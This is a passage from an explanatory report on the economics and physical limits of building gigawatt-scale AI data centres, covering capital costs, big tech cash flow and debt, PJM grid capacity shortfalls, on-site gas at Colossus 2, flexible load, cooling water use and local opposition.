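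The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, and the company missed it. Land clearing began in February 2025. By mid-June 2026, less than 16 months later, the site had 946 MW of IT power, or about 1.3 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's default overhead. The build was still much faster than Abilene's. xAI started with an existing building and installed its own gas turbines nearby.

Stargate's next large site, in Shackelford County near Abilene, is on a slower schedule. Construction began in the third quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the last of its ten buildings to start in November 2028, bringing the site to 1,400 MW of IT power at a total cost of $53 billion.

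### What does a gigawatt cost?

Epoch AI estimates capital cost at $38 billion per GW of IT power. About $26 billion of that goes to servers and network equipment, and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works such as substations. For Abilene, this comes to about $21 billion for servers and network equipment and $10 billion for the rest.

Epoch AI estimates the cost of every site at about $38 billion per GW, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. This gives $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, at 946 MW, and $6.4 billion for Huawei's Horinger campus, at 170 MW. Since both estimates use the same figure, they are not evidence that American and Chinese data centres cost the same per GW. Real costs vary with the hardware, the discount a buyer negotiates, local wages and tax breaks.

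An older Epoch AI figure of $44 billion per GW looks higher only because it is per GW of server power. IT power is about 1.14 times server power, so the older figure is equivalent to about $38.6 billion per GW of IT power ($44 billion ÷ 1.14).

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a cost breakdown by analysts at the investment firm Bernstein. Generators and turbines make up about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, uninterruptible power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. Memory makers receive another 3 to 4%.

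To compare these one-off costs with running costs, an analyst has to spread them over the life of the equipment. If the equipment lasts n years and money costs r a year, then

annual cost = capital cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

Epoch AI calculates that the factor after "capital cost" is 0.24 for servers and networks, and 0.13 for buildings. Applied to the $38 billion above, this gives

$26 billion × 0.24 + $12 billion × 0.13 ≈ $7.8 billion a year.

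Electricity is a small part of a gigawatt campus's annual cost. A site with 1 GW of IT power, a PUE of 1.14 and 71% utilisation uses about 7.1 TWh a year, which costs about $0.6 billion at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Epoch AI's full model, which uses its own cost inputs and includes maintenance, staff and taxes, the total is $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is about 7%.

A finished site that stands idle for a month wastes more than $600 million. A company can pay well above the usual price for power and still save money overall if the site opens a few months sooner.

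### What sets the pace besides electricity?

A data centre can't open until it has all its essential parts, including those that cost far less than the chips, such as transformers and switchgear (the heavy switches and circuit breakers that route power and isolate faults). Abilene's first two buildings could run from a 200 MW substation that dated from 2022. The 1 GW substation for the rest of the campus was still unfinished in January 2026, when Building 3 already appeared to have all its cooling and power equipment.

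AI developers have to reserve chips long before they use them. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before a planned share sale. Anthropic wrote that customer demand has consistently exceeded its supply. More processors alone would not fix such a shortage, because each AI chip also needs fast memory, which comes from a separate group of manufacturers.

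Large buyers commit money years in advance. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. These include multi-year agreements for computing infrastructure, inventory and energy.

Skilled labour matters most after the building has a roof, when electricians, pipefitters and network technicians connect the racks and test the cooling. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is missing. For Shackelford County, it adds six months to each building's official completion date.

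Recent company results suggest that supply is still tight. Microsoft planned about $50 billion of capital spending for July to September 2026 but spent $45.2 billion, because other companies were late delivering data centre capacity it had ordered. It cut its plan for the year by $5 billion for the same reason. Microsoft did not say which parts or trades caused the delay.

### Where does the money come from?

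Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were on track to spend more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 (Richter, 2025, *AI-Spending War and AI-Debt Pile-Up Could Squeeze Share Buybacks*). For 2026 they plan to spend $720 to 740 billion. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud business. Even so, Epoch AI puts US investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its share before the boom.

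The table gives the latest quarterly results. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. The spending figures for Amazon and Microsoft also include some leases.

| Company | Capital spending, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
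| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted this shortfall from company filings. It found that the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow by 23%. The trend lines crossed in the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on when the fit starts.

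The five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*. As expected, spending had overtaken cash flow, for the first time in data that begin in 2011. A year earlier, the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

Alphabet and Meta went negative sooner than Epoch AI's trends implied. Those trends pointed to early 2027 for Alphabet and late 2027 for Meta. One quarter is weak evidence, though, and Alphabet's result included a $5.2 billion EU fine and the cost of stockpiling its own chips for sale.

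These companies can have negative cash flow and still be profitable, because a company pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's expected life when it calculates profit. All five were profitable when Epoch AI published its analysis. But they still need money from elsewhere, and they first found it by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. They also borrowed, and in the third quarter alone Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, while Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares.

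Companies can use leases and joint ventures to bring in outside investors, as Meta did for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. It set up a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private credit (lending by funds instead of banks). According to Richter, the venture sold $27 billion of bonds, mostly to the asset manager Pimco. Meta will rent the site for four years at a time, and its rent will repay the lenders. Because the leases are short, accounting rules let Meta keep the debt off its own balance sheet.

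Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of this project and 20% of another in Texas. Together they are expected to cost $41 billion, so Meta's share would be about $8 billion. Meta starts paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Capital spending therefore understates what the companies have committed to. Alphabet alone reported $152 billion of obligations, largely for leases that have not yet begun.

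Oracle has the weakest finances of the five. Its capital spending was 174% of its operating cash flow in the year to May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Oracle now plans to limit outside financing and expects positive free cash flow in the second half of its 2028 financial year, according to Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026).

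### Are companies building too much?

The companies' main defence is that customers are buying everything they can supply. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Google's figure slightly overstates its cloud growth because it includes chips sold to other companies. Microsoft had $677 billion of signed business contracts still to fulfil, 73% more than a year before.

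Sceptics answer that some of this revenue is circular, because suppliers invest in AI companies that then spend the money on those suppliers' chips or cloud services. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Nvidia gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit when the Abilene expansion fell through and helped it look for a new tenant, so that the site would use Nvidia's chips and not AMD's.

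Anthropic's accounts are the best public test of the circular-money argument, and they mostly count against it because customers' money more than covers the company's present computing bill. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on computing, of which only $2.4 billion went on serving customers. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with it.

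The future bill is much larger. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion of computing contracts and estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. At its recent growth rate, the company would close that gap quickly. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time, while its own commitments are fixed.

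How long the chips last may matter even more than demand. Epoch AI calculates that a site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $7 billion a year if its IT equipment lasts seven years, and $13 billion if it lasts three. Alphabet generally assumes that its servers and network equipment will last six years. If they lasted only three, Alphabet would have to deduct twice as much from its profits each year for the same machines.

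Old chips keep working, and while computing is scarce somebody will rent them. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 1, which opened in 2024. But if power is the scarce input, an old chip takes up electricity that a better one could use. If performance per watt keeps rising by 30 to 40% a year, chips bought five years later will do about four to five times as much computing on the same power. An operator might then replace working chips early even if demand is strong. OpenAI was reportedly reluctant to fill the Abilene expansion with chips that would soon be a generation behind, which is an early example of the same calculation.

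It is harder to establish who would bear the losses. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tech leaders boost AI spending, but Alphabet's cash flow wins investor favor* (2025) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2025 that the worst case was "some loss and depreciation", after which the company would grow into the extra capacity. That is plausible for Meta, which has a large advertising business, but less so for a developer with a few tenants or a company as indebted as Oracle. The credit rating agency Fitch has warned that companies disclose too little about their customers and contract terms for outsiders to judge the exposure.

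Cancelled projects and lower spending are ambiguous evidence. Microsoft spent less than planned because its suppliers were late, which suggests a shortage. In June 2026 Crusoe stopped work on a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming at its customer's request, but still had 4.9 GW under contract elsewhere, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). The sceptics would have a much stronger case if customers began to abandon sites that already had power and chips, or if companies shortened the assumed lives of their servers and wrote down their value. Falling rents for chips only two or three years old would also support their case.

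The builders would be right if AI companies' revenue from outside customers kept pace with their contracts as the new capacity opened, and if chips bought in 2025 were still earning more than their replacement would in 2030. Cash flow should also recover, though S&P Global Ratings expects it to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six large companies and to recover only by 2029. Meta's lenders may not know whether the builders were right until 2033, when a four-year lease at Hyperion that starts in 2029 comes up for renewal.

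## Where does the electricity come from, and what limits it?

Data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. Their use rose 17% to 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects it to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total, which is almost the same as its forecast a year earlier. Investment has boomed since that forecast, but shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections make much faster growth before 2030 less likely.

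Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. All data centres together used 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. If AI-focused sites accounted for the whole increase, their use rose from 140 to 210 TWh, or 43% of the total for all data centres. Their share was lower if other data centres also used more.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. A Harvard-led study from November 2026 estimates that 403 US hyperscale sites used about 82 TWh in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. That is an average of about 23 MW per site, so a gigawatt campus is still very unusual.

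Data centres cluster, and each power line can carry only a limited amount of electricity. Even 12% would be manageable if the centres were spread evenly. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Developers in the United Kingdom have proposed 140 data centres that could need 50 GW in total. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

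### Why does a grid connection take years?

A company that wants to connect a large data centre first tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load, usually assuming high demand and the loss of a major line or power plant. If a line or transformer would overload, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost. The company signs a contract and usually pays a deposit. The utility can then order the equipment, which is in short supply, and start building.

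New power plants and large loads go through separate studies. In November 2026 PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, asked federal regulators to let it study them together, in 12 months instead of two years, The Business Times reported in *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*. One full study would replace the current three. A trade group for data centres fears that the combined process would be more complicated and cause longer delays. PJM does not expect to take the first applications until late November 2027, and a faster study would not speed up construction.

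Many requests for power are speculative. A developer can ask several utilities to supply the same project, then build wherever power is available first. Each request affects the studies for other customers, and utilities may plan for demand that never appears. PJM has no queue of its own for large loads and relies on what utilities report. PJM (2026) now requires utilities to state whether each project has a firm contract and to ask customers about duplicate requests elsewhere.

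The grid also needs enough power plants to meet peak demand, such as on a hot summer afternoon. Many of those plants stand idle for most of the year. A data centre runs day and night, so it adds nearly its full load to the peak. The body that oversees grid reliability in North America forecasts that US summer peak demand will rise by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers*.

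### PJM's missing 6,831 MW

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, and its area includes the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. It buys capacity in auctions, which means it pays power plants to be available when demand is high and pays some customers to cut their use. All sellers in the same area get the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. Customers pay for this capacity through their electricity bills.

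The table shows the last five auctions, with figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the amount by which supply exceeds forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
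| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Data centres caused only part of the first jump. For 2025/26, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity many of them could sell.

In its July 2026 auction for 2028/29, PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity. Utilities that supply their own customers added another 10,864 MW. The total was 6,831 MW short of the 156,013 MW PJM needs to meet its standard of one shortage in ten years. PJM (2026) says it may still be able to serve everyone, but with slimmer reserves and more risk. A study for Pennsylvania's regulator projects much worse reliability in 2030, with shortages in the region on more than 13 days a year in its worst case, according to *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026).

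A higher price would not have filled the gap. The last three auctions had a price cap, which PJM agreed with the states' governors and federal regulators. PJM simulated the July auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 and a total of $29.7 billion, but only 77 MW more capacity. The simulation reused sellers' actual offers, so it may understate what a higher price would attract. But the auction took place only 23 months before the delivery year, too late to build most power plants. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied 525 MW.

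Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total to data centres, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the cost. Much of this was for data centres that had not yet been built. In the December 2025 auction, such sites accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres, Utility Dive reports.

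Other customers share these costs. According to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, New Jersey's utility board said capacity prices were the main reason household bills rose by about $23 to $28 a month in June 2025. Effects vary by state and utility. Maryland's consumer advocate expected customers of the utility Pepco to pay only $2.50 a month more in 2026/27.

PJM wants to buy the missing capacity separately, with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of no more than $555 per MW per day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months. FERC's main concern was how PJM would divide the cost, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. In its revised plan, PJM (2026) would charge areas based on how much their large loads grow and would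 start taking bids in March 2027.

PJM may need to buy far less than 6,831 MW. Utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think the amount could be as small as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The estimated shortfall can shrink by 90% in a few months because its size depends largely on whose forecast is used. The market monitor and consumer advocates therefore want PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction until it removes data centres from the forecast. They argue that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars for nothing, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

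PJM has also proposed that new sites of 50 MW or more bring their own supply or lose power first in a shortage. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that the rule would exempt existing sites, and that PJM would depend on utilities and states to make the cuts. Developers therefore have a second reason, besides speed, to find their own electricity.

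### Can data centres bring their own power?

On-site gas is the most common answer in the United States. Small turbines arrive on trailers and can start within months if the site has a gas supply. But a site without a grid connection needs its own spare generators, whereas the grid shares them among millions of customers. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas generators. Turbines are also scarce, because orders rose by 70% in 2025. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030.

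Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They come in small modules that installers can add quickly, and they cause much less local air pollution than turbines. But they usually cost more to buy, and they still need a gas pipeline and emit carbon dioxide.

Besides smoothing the chips' power swings, batteries can carry a site through a shortage of a few hours. Running a 1 GW site for four hours takes 4 GWh of storage. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Batteries only store electricity, so the site still needs another source.

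Restarting a closed nuclear plant is faster than building one, because the reactor and much of the grid connection already exist. The owners of three US plants are trying this. All three projects have in some form used connection rights transferred from other power plants. Duane Arnold in Iowa, for example, is using rights from a solar plant. Few other closed reactors are fit to restart.

New nuclear reactors may supply data centres in the 2030s. By early 2026, data centre operators had conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These agreements help developers raise money but do not guarantee that the reactors will be built, and few small reactors operate anywhere in the world.

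Solar panels are cheap and quick to install, but they need a lot of land and storage. In a sunny place, panels produce on average about a quarter of their rated power. A site that draws a constant 1 GW would therefore need at least 4 GW of panels, plus about 15 GWh of batteries for an ordinary night and more for cloudy days. The 100 MW solar farm under construction at Colossus 1 would supply about 25 MW on average. Gas can cover the cloudy days and replace many of the batteries, but the site would then need turbines and a pipeline.

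### Colossus 2 and the turbines across the state line

Colossus 2, in Memphis, is the largest test of on-site gas so far. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that the owner, then called xAI, had already used mobile turbines to start Colossus 1 within four months, when waits for grid power in places such as Virginia exceeded five years. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a former power plant site just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, and ran power lines from there to the data centre. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have expected faster approval in Mississippi. The Memphis buildings also lacked a large gas pipeline.

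The power plant had 18 temporary turbines in summer 2025, 27 by late 2025 and about 59 in mid-May 2026, with a capacity of around 1.3 GW. A battery facility next to the data centre has been connected since September 2025.

Those turbines ran without air permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator exempts mobile turbines for up to a year, and it counts these as mobile because they stand on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law treats them as stationary because they cannot move under their own power. The difference matters to people nearby because a permit can limit the turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

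In March 2026 the regulator approved 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity. In April the law centre appealed against that permit and, together with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the environmental group Earthjustice, sued over the temporary turbines. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 of these, but the regulator confirmed 46. In mid-May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the temporary turbines down. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. At that point it had not installed any of the permanent turbines.

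Colossus 2 could not draw backup power from the grid. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was studying connections between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, but the company had not made a final request. Even the largest would not power the whole site.

The site also seems to have had little spare generating capacity. At full load in June 2026 it would have needed about 1.3 GW, roughly what the turbines could supply in May. Under the IEA's rule, it would have had 1.7 to 2.3 GW of generation. Either the site used less power than its capacity suggests, or the company accepted a greater risk of outages than is normal for a data centre. By November IT power had risen to 1,246 MW, so the company has almost certainly added more generation since May. It has ordered five large turbines totalling 1.9 GW.

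The company could afford to pay for speed. In 2026 its parent, SpaceX, agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and more turbines for $925 million. Even if all of them were for Colossus 2, they would add only 5% to the $58 billion that Epoch AI expects the finished campus to cost.

### How much could flexible demand free up?

A data centre that can reduce its electricity use for a few hours a year needs much less new infrastructure. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much new flexible load the US grid could take, based on 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand.

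The researchers assumed that each area could serve its highest past summer and winter peaks. They then added a constant new load to the hourly records of past demand. Whenever the total went above the peak, the new load had to give way:

cut in each hour = existing demand + new load − past peak (or zero, if this is negative)

curtailment rate = all cuts in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

Suppose an area's peak is 100 GW and a group of data centres adds 5 GW. The data centres can run at full power when other customers use 90 GW, but have to cut their use by 3 GW when the others use 98 GW. The researchers increased the new load until the curtailment rate reached a chosen level.

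Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study* reports that the grid could take 76 GW of new load, or 10% of national peak demand, at a curtailment rate of 0.25%. At 0.5%, it could take nearly 100 GW, including 18 GW in PJM, according to S&P Global. A site can make the cuts by pausing work, moving it to another site or running its own generators.

A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to stopping completely for 22 hours a year. For a site with 1 GW of IT power, those hours would cost about $20 million, while opening a month late would cost more than $600 million. An operator should therefore accept the cuts if they bring the opening forward by even a few days.

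The same logic suggests that PJM could avoid much of its shortfall. Its capacity requirement is about 0.94 times forecast peak demand, so if customers agreed to cut roughly 7.3 GW of load at the peak, the requirement would fall by 6,831 MW.

Developers can probably connect less than the estimated 76 GW. Duke's Nicholas Institute, which published the study, calls the figure a first-order estimate. The estimate does not account for whether local lines can carry the power, so a particular site may have no room even if its region does. It also assumes that the grid can still meet its old peaks comfortably, which is doubtful in PJM, where reserves are below target. Each new data centre also leaves less headroom for the next, so everyone has to cut back more often.

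Operators also have to be willing and able to cut their power use. In the best-known field trial, in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2025, the software company Emerald AI reduced the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours when demand was high, while keeping each job within agreed limits on delay. The trial shows that ordinary AI work can be flexible, but the cluster drew less than a thousandth of the power of a gigawatt campus. Slowing only part of a training run across 100,000 chips is harder, and customers waiting for an answer will notice a pause.

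Grid operators are starting to offer the bargain formally. FERC has required PJM to create cheaper or faster grid services for customers who are located beside power plants and agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). The number of companies that sign up will be better evidence than any calculation of whether they find the trade worthwhile.

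### China has more power than chips

China builds power plants much faster. According to its National Energy Administration, it added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, more than twice PJM's total capacity. More than four-fifths of the new capacity was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity, but the difference is still very large.

Plentiful electricity helps China make up for less efficient chips. Huawei's Horinger campus needs more power for each unit of computing, which would be a serious handicap where electricity is scarce but is a modest one where it is plentiful. Empty racks in the surrounding district suggest that it has more buildings and power than it has chips or customers to use them, the opposite of the situation in much of the United States.

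### Does electricity stop the build-out?

Difficulty getting power has so far delayed and moved projects more than it has stopped them. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt without any grid connection. OpenAI moved its planned expansion from Abilene to other sites, partly because of the wait for power, but did not cancel it.

Price is unlikely to stop the largest companies either. At PJM's proposed ceiling of $555 per MW per day, 1 GW of capacity costs about $200 million a year, less than 3% of the annual cost of the equipment and buildings it would serve. Households cannot afford higher prices as easily, so political resistance may limit the build-out before cost does.

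The physical limit is more serious for the industry than for any one campus. The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies an extra 465 TWh a year, equal to 53 GW running day and night. Even at the top of the IEA's range, on-site gas would cover only about half of that. The rest depends mainly on the grid, where one company's new connection can delay another's. Six US grid operators have proposed new rules on connections, costs and curtailment. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) predicts that these rules will determine how fast projects get power and how often they have to give it up.

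## What else decides where data centres can be built?

A developer that has found electricity still needs land, fibre-optic cables, a way to remove heat, and permission to build. In the United States, permission has become much harder to get. Voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), a summary of studies by the Pew Research Center.

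### Land, tax and speed

Land is cheap compared with the machines that stand on it. *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), drawing on the Washington Post, reports that Amazon paid $427 million in 2026 for a 122-acre former university campus in Ashburn, Virginia, in the middle of the northern Virginia cluster. That is $3.5 million an acre. In Hunt County, Texas, the developer Giga Energy is building a 60 MW site on about 30 acres, BIC Magazine reports. At that density, a gigawatt campus would need about 500 acres. The land would cost about $1.75 billion even at Ashburn's price, less than 5% of the roughly $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt campus. Rural land attracts developers mainly because large plots are available there.

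A tax break can be worth as much as the land. Texas exempts the equipment in qualifying data centres from its 6.25% state sales tax. The exemption saves an operator about $1.6 billion on $26 billion of servers and network equipment, and the operator can save again when it replaces them.

Speed may be worth more than either, because every month of delay is expensive. Developers therefore prefer places where officials decide quickly and the zoning already allows data centres. Climate also matters, because cool air reduces the electricity needed for cooling, while ice storms, floods and extreme heat can stop a site, as winter weather did at Abilene.

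### How close to the users?

Training can happen almost anywhere because nobody is waiting for each result and the finished model is a file that can be sent over fibre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 80 seconds. A remote campus needs much more fibre if it has to train a model jointly with another campus.

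Most chatbot traffic can also travel far, because one short delay hardly matters. Delays add up when a task needs many exchanges in sequence. A round trip to a database 10,000 km away by fibre takes a tenth of a second, so an AI agent that makes 200 queries in sequence spends 20 seconds waiting. The operator can avoid this by putting the database beside the model. Cars and video game players need fast responses wherever they are, so they need computers nearby. Some customers also have to keep their data within a particular country.

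Data centres for ordinary cloud computing have stronger reasons to cluster. Cloud companies keep live copies of customers' data in separate buildings, and the software may wait for both copies to update before it continues. When the buildings are 100 km apart, travel time adds a millisecond to each update. This helps explain why 87% of existing US data centres are in urban areas and 89% are within five miles of another. About two-thirds of planned sites are rural, according to Hatfield.

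### How much water does cooling use?

Operators measure water use in litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of computing. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules of heat, and evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. A cooling tower that removes all the heat by evaporation therefore loses

3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 litres per kWh.

When water evaporates in a cooling tower, its minerals stay behind, so the operator has to drain some of the remaining water and add fresh water. If the operator lets the minerals reach four times their original concentration, a tower that evaporates 1.5 litres per kWh needs 1.5 × 4/3 = 2 litres per kWh in total.

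A campus with 1 GW of IT power, running at 70% of capacity, would then use about 12 billion litres a year. That is 34 million litres a day, or roughly what 30,000 American homes use. Most sites use less, because many do not cool by evaporation or do so only in hot weather. Figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for 2023 imply an average of about 0.4 litres per kWh across US data centres.

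The alternative is to blow outside air over dry coils. Giga Energy says its Texas site will use only as much local water as two homes, for sinks and toilets. If the same 60 MW site relied entirely on evaporation, it would need about 2 million litres a day, as much as 1,800 homes. Developers often call the dry design "closed-loop", but the term can mislead. The liquid that touches the servers nearly always circulates in a closed loop, and a site with such a loop can still evaporate water in a tower outside.

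Dry cooling uses more electricity, especially on hot days. If it adds 0.1 kWh for every kWh of computing, the gigawatt campus uses an extra 0.6 TWh a year. That costs about $50 million, which is small beside an annual cost of $8.5 billion. The limit on the grid connection matters more. With 1 GW of facility power, raising the peak PUE from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the power left for computing from 909 to 833 MW, so an operator that is short of power loses 8% of its computing capacity to save water. Chips that tolerate warmer coolant reduce this loss, because outside air can then cool them without a chiller.

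Power stations also use water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that generating the electricity US data centres buy uses about 4.5 litres per kWh, including evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. The extra 0.1 kWh needed for dry cooling would therefore use 0.45 litres elsewhere, and dry cooling would still save about 1.5 litres overall. If the extra electricity came from wind or solar power, generating it would use almost no water.

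The laboratory estimates that US data centres used 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, less than the country's public water systems withdraw in half a day. But a dry county cannot draw on another region's rivers. In a district of 30,000 homes, a site that needs 34 million litres a day could use as much water as all the households combined, and it would need the most in hot weather, when supplies are often lowest. Residents who worry about their wells therefore need local figures, since a town can run short of water when the country as a whole does not.

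### Why do residents object?

In March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed an AI data centre in their local area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Most Democrats and most Republicans opposed local data centres, though Democrats were more often strongly opposed.

The 71% probably includes many people with weak views, because the level of opposition depends on the answers a poll offers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), which included a neutral answer, found that opposition to construction rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Views of AI itself hardly changed over those months, and heavy users of AI opposed local data centres about as often as non-users. The growing opposition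 therefore seems to come more from the buildings and their effects than from a general turn against AI.

Pew's surveys show the same trend. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) covers the latest survey, of 10,548 adults in July and August.

| Share who call data centres "mostly bad" for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
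| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Others mentioned noise, pollution, traffic and higher bills. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

Developers reply that a large customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, an advocacy newsletter, cites Alabama Power, which plans to cut rates by $160 million in 2027, mainly because of revenue from data centres. That averages $100 for each of its 1.6 million customers. In PJM, however, the market monitor blames data centres for billions of dollars of extra costs. New customers spread the cost of a grid that has room for them, but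 raise prices where supply is short. Other customers' costs also depend on the data centre's contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that in July a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades.

The jobs argument for data centres is weaker once construction ends. Giga Energy expects its Hunt County site to need 300 construction workers but only 24 permanent staff. At Abilene, Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

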